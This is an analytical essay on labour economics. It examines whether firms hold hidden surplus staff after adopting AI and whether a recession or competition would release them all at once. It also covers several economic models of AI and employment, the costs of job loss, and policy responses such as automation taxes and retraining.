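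Another approach would be to ask office managers how few hours of labor they would need for their current work, as Fay and Medoff asked plant managers in the 1980s. But managers could give only rough answers if employees are keeping quiet about their spare time, whereas output records don't depend on anyone admitting to it. If a team of ten claims handlers loses one and settles as many claims as before, with no extra hours, delays or errors, it had one more handler than it needed.

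## Would hidden displacement emerge slowly or all at once?

An office with spare staff can shrink gradually through resignations without anyone outside noticing. A recession could instead make thousands of firms look for spare staff to cut in the same few months. The people who lose their jobs would find it much harder to get other work if many others were looking too.

### Why a recession might bring the cuts

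In October 2026 Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, argued that automation eliminates few jobs while the economy is healthy and many more when it slows. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes his main evidence, which resembles Jaimovich and Siu's. The share of Americans in routine jobs fell in steps, during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. Briggs expects AI to follow this pattern and make the next recession worse.

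Briggs also estimated that each 1 percent past technologies added to productivity was followed by a cumulative rise of 0.5 to 0.6 points in the rate at which people left or lost their jobs, and a fall of about 0.2 points in the hiring rate, according to 赵 in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*. Goldman expects AI to eventually raise productivity by 15 percent. At those rates, AI would displace up to 9 percent of workers, and slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3 percent.

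The effect on unemployment, usually 0.3 to 0.4 points, was 0.1 to 0.2 points larger when unemployment was already rising. Briggs also studied 25 occupations that technology had hit hard, including photo processors, file clerks and travel agents. On average they lost 25 percent of their jobs in five years, and about 4 percent more for each point national unemployment rose.

By these figures, a recession speeds up job losses but does not cause most of them. If unemployment rose by three points, the 25 occupations would lose an extra 12 percent of their jobs, which is about half the average loss. The steps in routine employment are weaker evidence, because steady automation can produce them too.

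Briggs also mostly describes work that firms have not automated yet. Only 23 percent of American establishments use AI in any of their regular processes. A firm that waits for a slump before it automates has no surplus workers until then, so there is no hidden displacement. A firm that already runs the software but has kept its staff could cut much faster, because it would not have to buy or install anything first.

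Some managers may have reasons to keep such a surplus for as long as they can afford it. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the political writer Richard Hanania's list of possible reasons, which includes having people to boss around, having someone to share the blame, and not wanting to feel like a bad guy. The list is speculative, but none of these motives depends on what the employee produces, and all are harder to act on when a budget shrinks.

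So far the cuts have not come. Employers laid off 1 percent of their workers in September 2026, and new unemployment claims were at a record low in November. Goldman's outlook for 2027 forecasts no recession and one more year of little hiring and little firing before AI displaces more people.

### What struggling firms expect

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026, mostly reaching chief executives and board members. They asked how the availability of AI would affect hiring over the next two years. Among the 129 firms whose revenue had fallen in the last quarter and that expected another fall in the next, 41.9 percent thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5 percent of firms whose revenue was neither falling nor rising in both quarters. The gap was wider for experienced staff, at 41 percent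 against 23 percent.

This fits Briggs's argument, but the answers from growing firms do not. Of the firms whose revenue had risen and was expected to rise again, 49 percent foresaw no effect on entry-level hiring and 11 percent foresaw an increase. That leaves about 40 percent expecting a decrease, almost as many as among the firms in trouble. Perhaps any large change in a business makes its managers rethink which workers they need.

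Rost and Stephany did not plan this comparison in advance and warn against reading it as cause and effect. A firm with falling sales needs fewer beginners regardless of AI, and its managers may attribute this to AI. The question was also about hiring, so even the struggling firms may intend to shrink through attrition rather than layoffs.

### Rivals and falling share prices

Competition could force job cuts even without a recession. Once one firm cuts its staff and its prices, every other firm in that market has to follow or lose money, so firms could shed within months surplus workers who had built up over years.

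Block, a payments company, cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, *The AI Layoff Trap*, 2026). September's layoff figures show no sign of this yet.

The leanest rivals are likely to be new firms. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites two studies that found 10 to 20 percent more new firms in industries where AI is most useful to founders. But official data up to the first quarter of 2026 do not show new workplaces adding more jobs in industries more exposed to AI. New firms also took a long time to gain a large share of jobs in the computer age. American firms that opened in 1978 or later had 42 percent of payroll jobs by 1998.

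Falling share prices are another possible trigger. On November 5, 2026, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. A long slide would push technology companies to cut costs and leave shareholders with less to spend. It would also make data centers harder to finance, which could slow automation. Goldman published its outlook ten days after the sell-off and still forecast 2.4 percent growth for 2027.

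### Why the release might be slow

If no shock comes, ordinary attrition could clear a one-time surplus of 20 percent in about two years. Slow adoption would keep the surplus from growing large.

On a Goldman Sachs podcast, Neil Thompson of MIT says that a capable AI model is only the first step toward changing a job. The employer must also give the model the information it needs, such as a clinic's private patient records, and the system must cost less to run than the people it would replace. Thompson expects large businesses to automate before small ones, and many minor tasks to remain unautomated for a long time. His research found that AI's abilities usually spread like a rising tide rather than a crashing wave, so workers and employers can see the change coming, though it can still happen fast.

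New jobs could absorb many displaced workers. On the same podcast, Briggs puts the displacement at 15 million American workers over ten years, or 1.5 million a year. The United States already creates about 30 million jobs a year and loses 29 million, so creating 5 percent more would be enough to offset it. Briggs expects AI to add less than one percentage point to unemployment in any single year. That estimate assumes the displacement is spread out, so it is compatible with his warning about recessions.

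Daron Acemoglu, also of MIT, expects net job losses of less than 2 to 4 percent within five years. He thinks the losses could be larger over 10 to 15 years if developers keep building AI that replaces workers instead of helping them.

### Three models of AI and employment

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* models a 50 percent improvement in the efficiency of AI computing, along with a reduction in the effort needed to start new projects. Firms can use the cheaper method for existing products immediately but take years to find more customers for them. If the improvement arrives all at once, firms need fewer hours to make what they can sell, and paid hours fall by 4.6 percent. Hours recover after about three years, as sales grow and new products reach the market. If the improvement is spread over seven years, hours never fall by more than 0.23 percent.

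The result depends on how long sales take to grow. When existing products can expand immediately, even the sudden improvement reduces hours by only 0.07 percent. Wages can adjust freely, and they fall by 9 percent after the sudden improvement before recovering.

Firms in this model stop paying for hours as soon as AI saves them. If real firms kept paying for those hours for seven years and then all stopped together, hours would probably drop much as they do in the sudden case, even though the technology had spread slowly.

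*Displacement Is Endogenous* simulates 300 people and 25 firms, with AI systems that apply for the same jobs at 70 percent of the human wage. A firm replaces a person when the saving over 12 periods exceeds the cost of firing. If the wage is 1, the firm saves 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 and firing costs 2, so it replaces the person. On average, 12.2 fewer people have jobs at the end than without AI.

Raising the cost of firing to 8 effectively bans dismissals and reduces the loss to 5.0 jobs, all of them vacancies filled by AI systems instead of people. Wages are fixed, and the outcome depends heavily on how much more customers buy when prices fall. With dismissals allowed, the loss is 21.6 jobs when customers buy little more and 0.8 when they buy much more.

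In *Labor, Despite AI* (2026), Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues built a model in which AI needs data that workers produce while doing their jobs. A firm can automate part of a job and keep the worker, or dismiss the worker and rely on the data it has collected. The researchers estimated the model from US tax records and business surveys, then simulated extreme changes over 20 years, including a 90 percent fall in the cost of adopting AI and a ninefold rise in the share of skills it can replace. Unemployment started at 4.5 percent, and its long-run level never rose above 6.3 percent in these simulations.

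Unemployment stays low because people and data produce more together than separately, so most firms automate only part of the job and workers retrain for the rest. If data became a perfect substitute for people and AI could replace many more skills, long-run unemployment would reach 14.8 percent. The estimate of how well people and data work together comes from firms that adopted AI in 2021 and 2022, and Chequer and colleagues caution that it may not capture what newer systems can do.

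### How many people could move at once?

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, holds the amount of automation fixed and changes only its speed. AI eventually takes over 35 percent of work, and displaced workers need retraining or other help before they can start new jobs. The system that provides this help has a limited capacity. If *U* is the share of the workforce waiting and *Z* is the most that the system can handle in a year, the share that moves into new work each year is

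*Z* × (1 − *e*^(−1.26*U*/*Z*)).

The 1.26 comes from American training records and means a move takes about ten months when nobody has to queue. In the main scenario, *Z* is 2.6 percent of the workforce.

| Share of workforce waiting | Share that moves into new work each year | Average wait at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1 year |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 2.6% | 3.8 years |

Some people give up during a long wait for work and leave the labor force, often for early retirement or disability benefits. This happens to 8 percent of displaced workers when the main phase of adoption takes 14.6 years, and to 26 percent when it takes 4.4 years. By Levy Yeyati's measure of welfare, the faster path is better only if AI's remaining productivity gain exceeds 7.2 percent.

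The capacity figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured how many people the American economy can retrain in a year. But a hidden surplus could still be dangerous. If firms kept displaced workers for years and then released them together, the queue for retraining would be as long as if AI had arrived overnight.

| Model | What drives the result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *AI and the Two Margins of Work* | How long sales take to grow | Firms that pay for hours they don't need |
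| *Displacement Is Endogenous* | The cost of firing and the response of customers | Changes in wages |
| Chequer and colleagues | How much better people and data work together | Evidence from recent AI systems |
| Levy Yeyati | The capacity to retrain people | Firms that delay dismissals |

None of the four includes an employer who secretly or unknowingly keeps surplus workers, so they cannot predict how large a hidden surplus would become or what would end it. They can only indicate what might happen to people afterward.

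### What the timing means for the people released

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) followed American men through Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. Men who lost their jobs in a mass layoff lost an average of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the next 20 years if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. Both figures discount future losses by 5 percent a year. The men were under 50 and had held their jobs for at least three years, according to NBER's *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*, so the figures may not apply to women or newer employees.

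For someone earning $60,000 a year, these losses come to $84,000 and $168,000. Suppose an employer keeps this person for two years after AI has taken over the job, then dismisses them. Discounted to today, the loss is $76,000 if unemployment is still low and $152,000 if it is above 8 percent. Compared with immediate dismissal, the delay saves the worker $8,000 if unemployment stays low but costs $68,000 if it rises above 8 percent. Immediate dismissal would be better for the worker if the chance of that rise were more than about 10 percent. Someone who could stay until retirement would be better off staying.

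Secrecy makes this worse, because people who don't know that their jobs are surplus have no reason to look for others while unemployment is low.

Staying in a surplus job may also make it harder to find work later. Pierfrancesco Mei of Goldman found that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing the job. The extra delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people. In earlier waves of technological change, workers with less tenure in the lost job did better, probably because their skills were easier to use elsewhere. Surplus employees grow older and gain tenure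 every year, while their job skills become less useful.

These people lost their jobs while unemployment was low, so their experience may understate what would happen in a recession.

### Delay the release or help people move?

Limits on dismissal, subsidies for short-time work and job guarantees all delay the release of hidden displacement. The strongest case for them comes from Levy Yeyati's queue model. Each person displaced at the peak costs the others waiting for work a total of 1.29 years of average earnings, because they all wait longer and some give up. Someone displaced five years later costs the others only 0.46 years, in the same present-day terms. Employers have no reason to consider this cost, so they may dismiss workers sooner than is best for everyone.

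Delaying job losses helps only if it spreads them out over time. A policy that keeps thousands of workers on the payroll until the money runs out releases them all at once. GM's Jobs Bank closed in February 2009, when hardly anyone in Detroit was hiring. A limit on dismissals also does little for people outside the firm, who still lose 5.0 jobs in the simulation.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favor taxing automation, for a different reason. If AI costs $1,500 a month and replaces a worker who earns $5,000, the firm saves $3,500. If the worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, and spends half of any income on the industry's products, the industry loses $1,750 in sales. But if ten firms share the market, the firm that automated loses only $175 of that. With these figures, firms in a very competitive market automate twice as much as would maximize their joint profits.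 In the model, a tax on each automated task removes the excess, retraining only reduces it, and a basic income leaves it unchanged.

By the same logic, surplus workers who stay on a payroll keep spending, which supports other firms' sales. But the basic model holds output fixed and assumes that each automated task eliminates a job immediately. The problem also nearly disappears in the model if displaced workers soon find equally good jobs. Setting the tax would require estimating the lost sales in each industry, and too high a tax would discourage useful automation.

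Other policies would let the release happen and help people through it. Chequer and colleagues design an insurance fund, financed by a 0.74 percent tax on firms' profits and data sales, that pays about $120,000 to people who lose their jobs to full automation. They assume that only a tenth of those people would successfully claim. The fund would suit a sudden release better than a slow one, because when firms shrink by attrition, the only people to compensate are the applicants they never hired.

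More retraining places would shorten the queue. When Levy Yeyati doubles capacity, the cost that each person displaced at the peak imposes on others falls from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.31. The American system would have to grow enormously to make a difference at this scale. Its main federal program trained 37,119 displaced workers in the 2024 program year, about 2.5 percent of the 1.5 million a year that Briggs expects AI to displace. Many people retrain in other ways or need no training, but governments would need time to hire instructors and open courses.

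Keeping unemployment low may help displaced workers as much as any program. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on Davis and von Wachter's findings, argues that structural change is very costly unless the Federal Reserve and other authorities keep demand high. High demand would help workers regardless of why they lost their jobs, so officials would not have to decide whether AI was to blame. But central banks cannot always prevent a recession, and in late 2026 American inflation was still high enough to make low interest rates risky.

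There is therefore a stronger case for helping people move to new jobs as a permanent policy, while delaying departures is useful mainly until training capacity catches up. The two could work together if employers had to give long notice, stagger departures and let people retrain while still on the payroll. Surplus workers have time to retrain, and those who finished before they left would not join the queue for training. But employers would have to say openly who was surplus, which many managers and employees now have good reasons to avoid.
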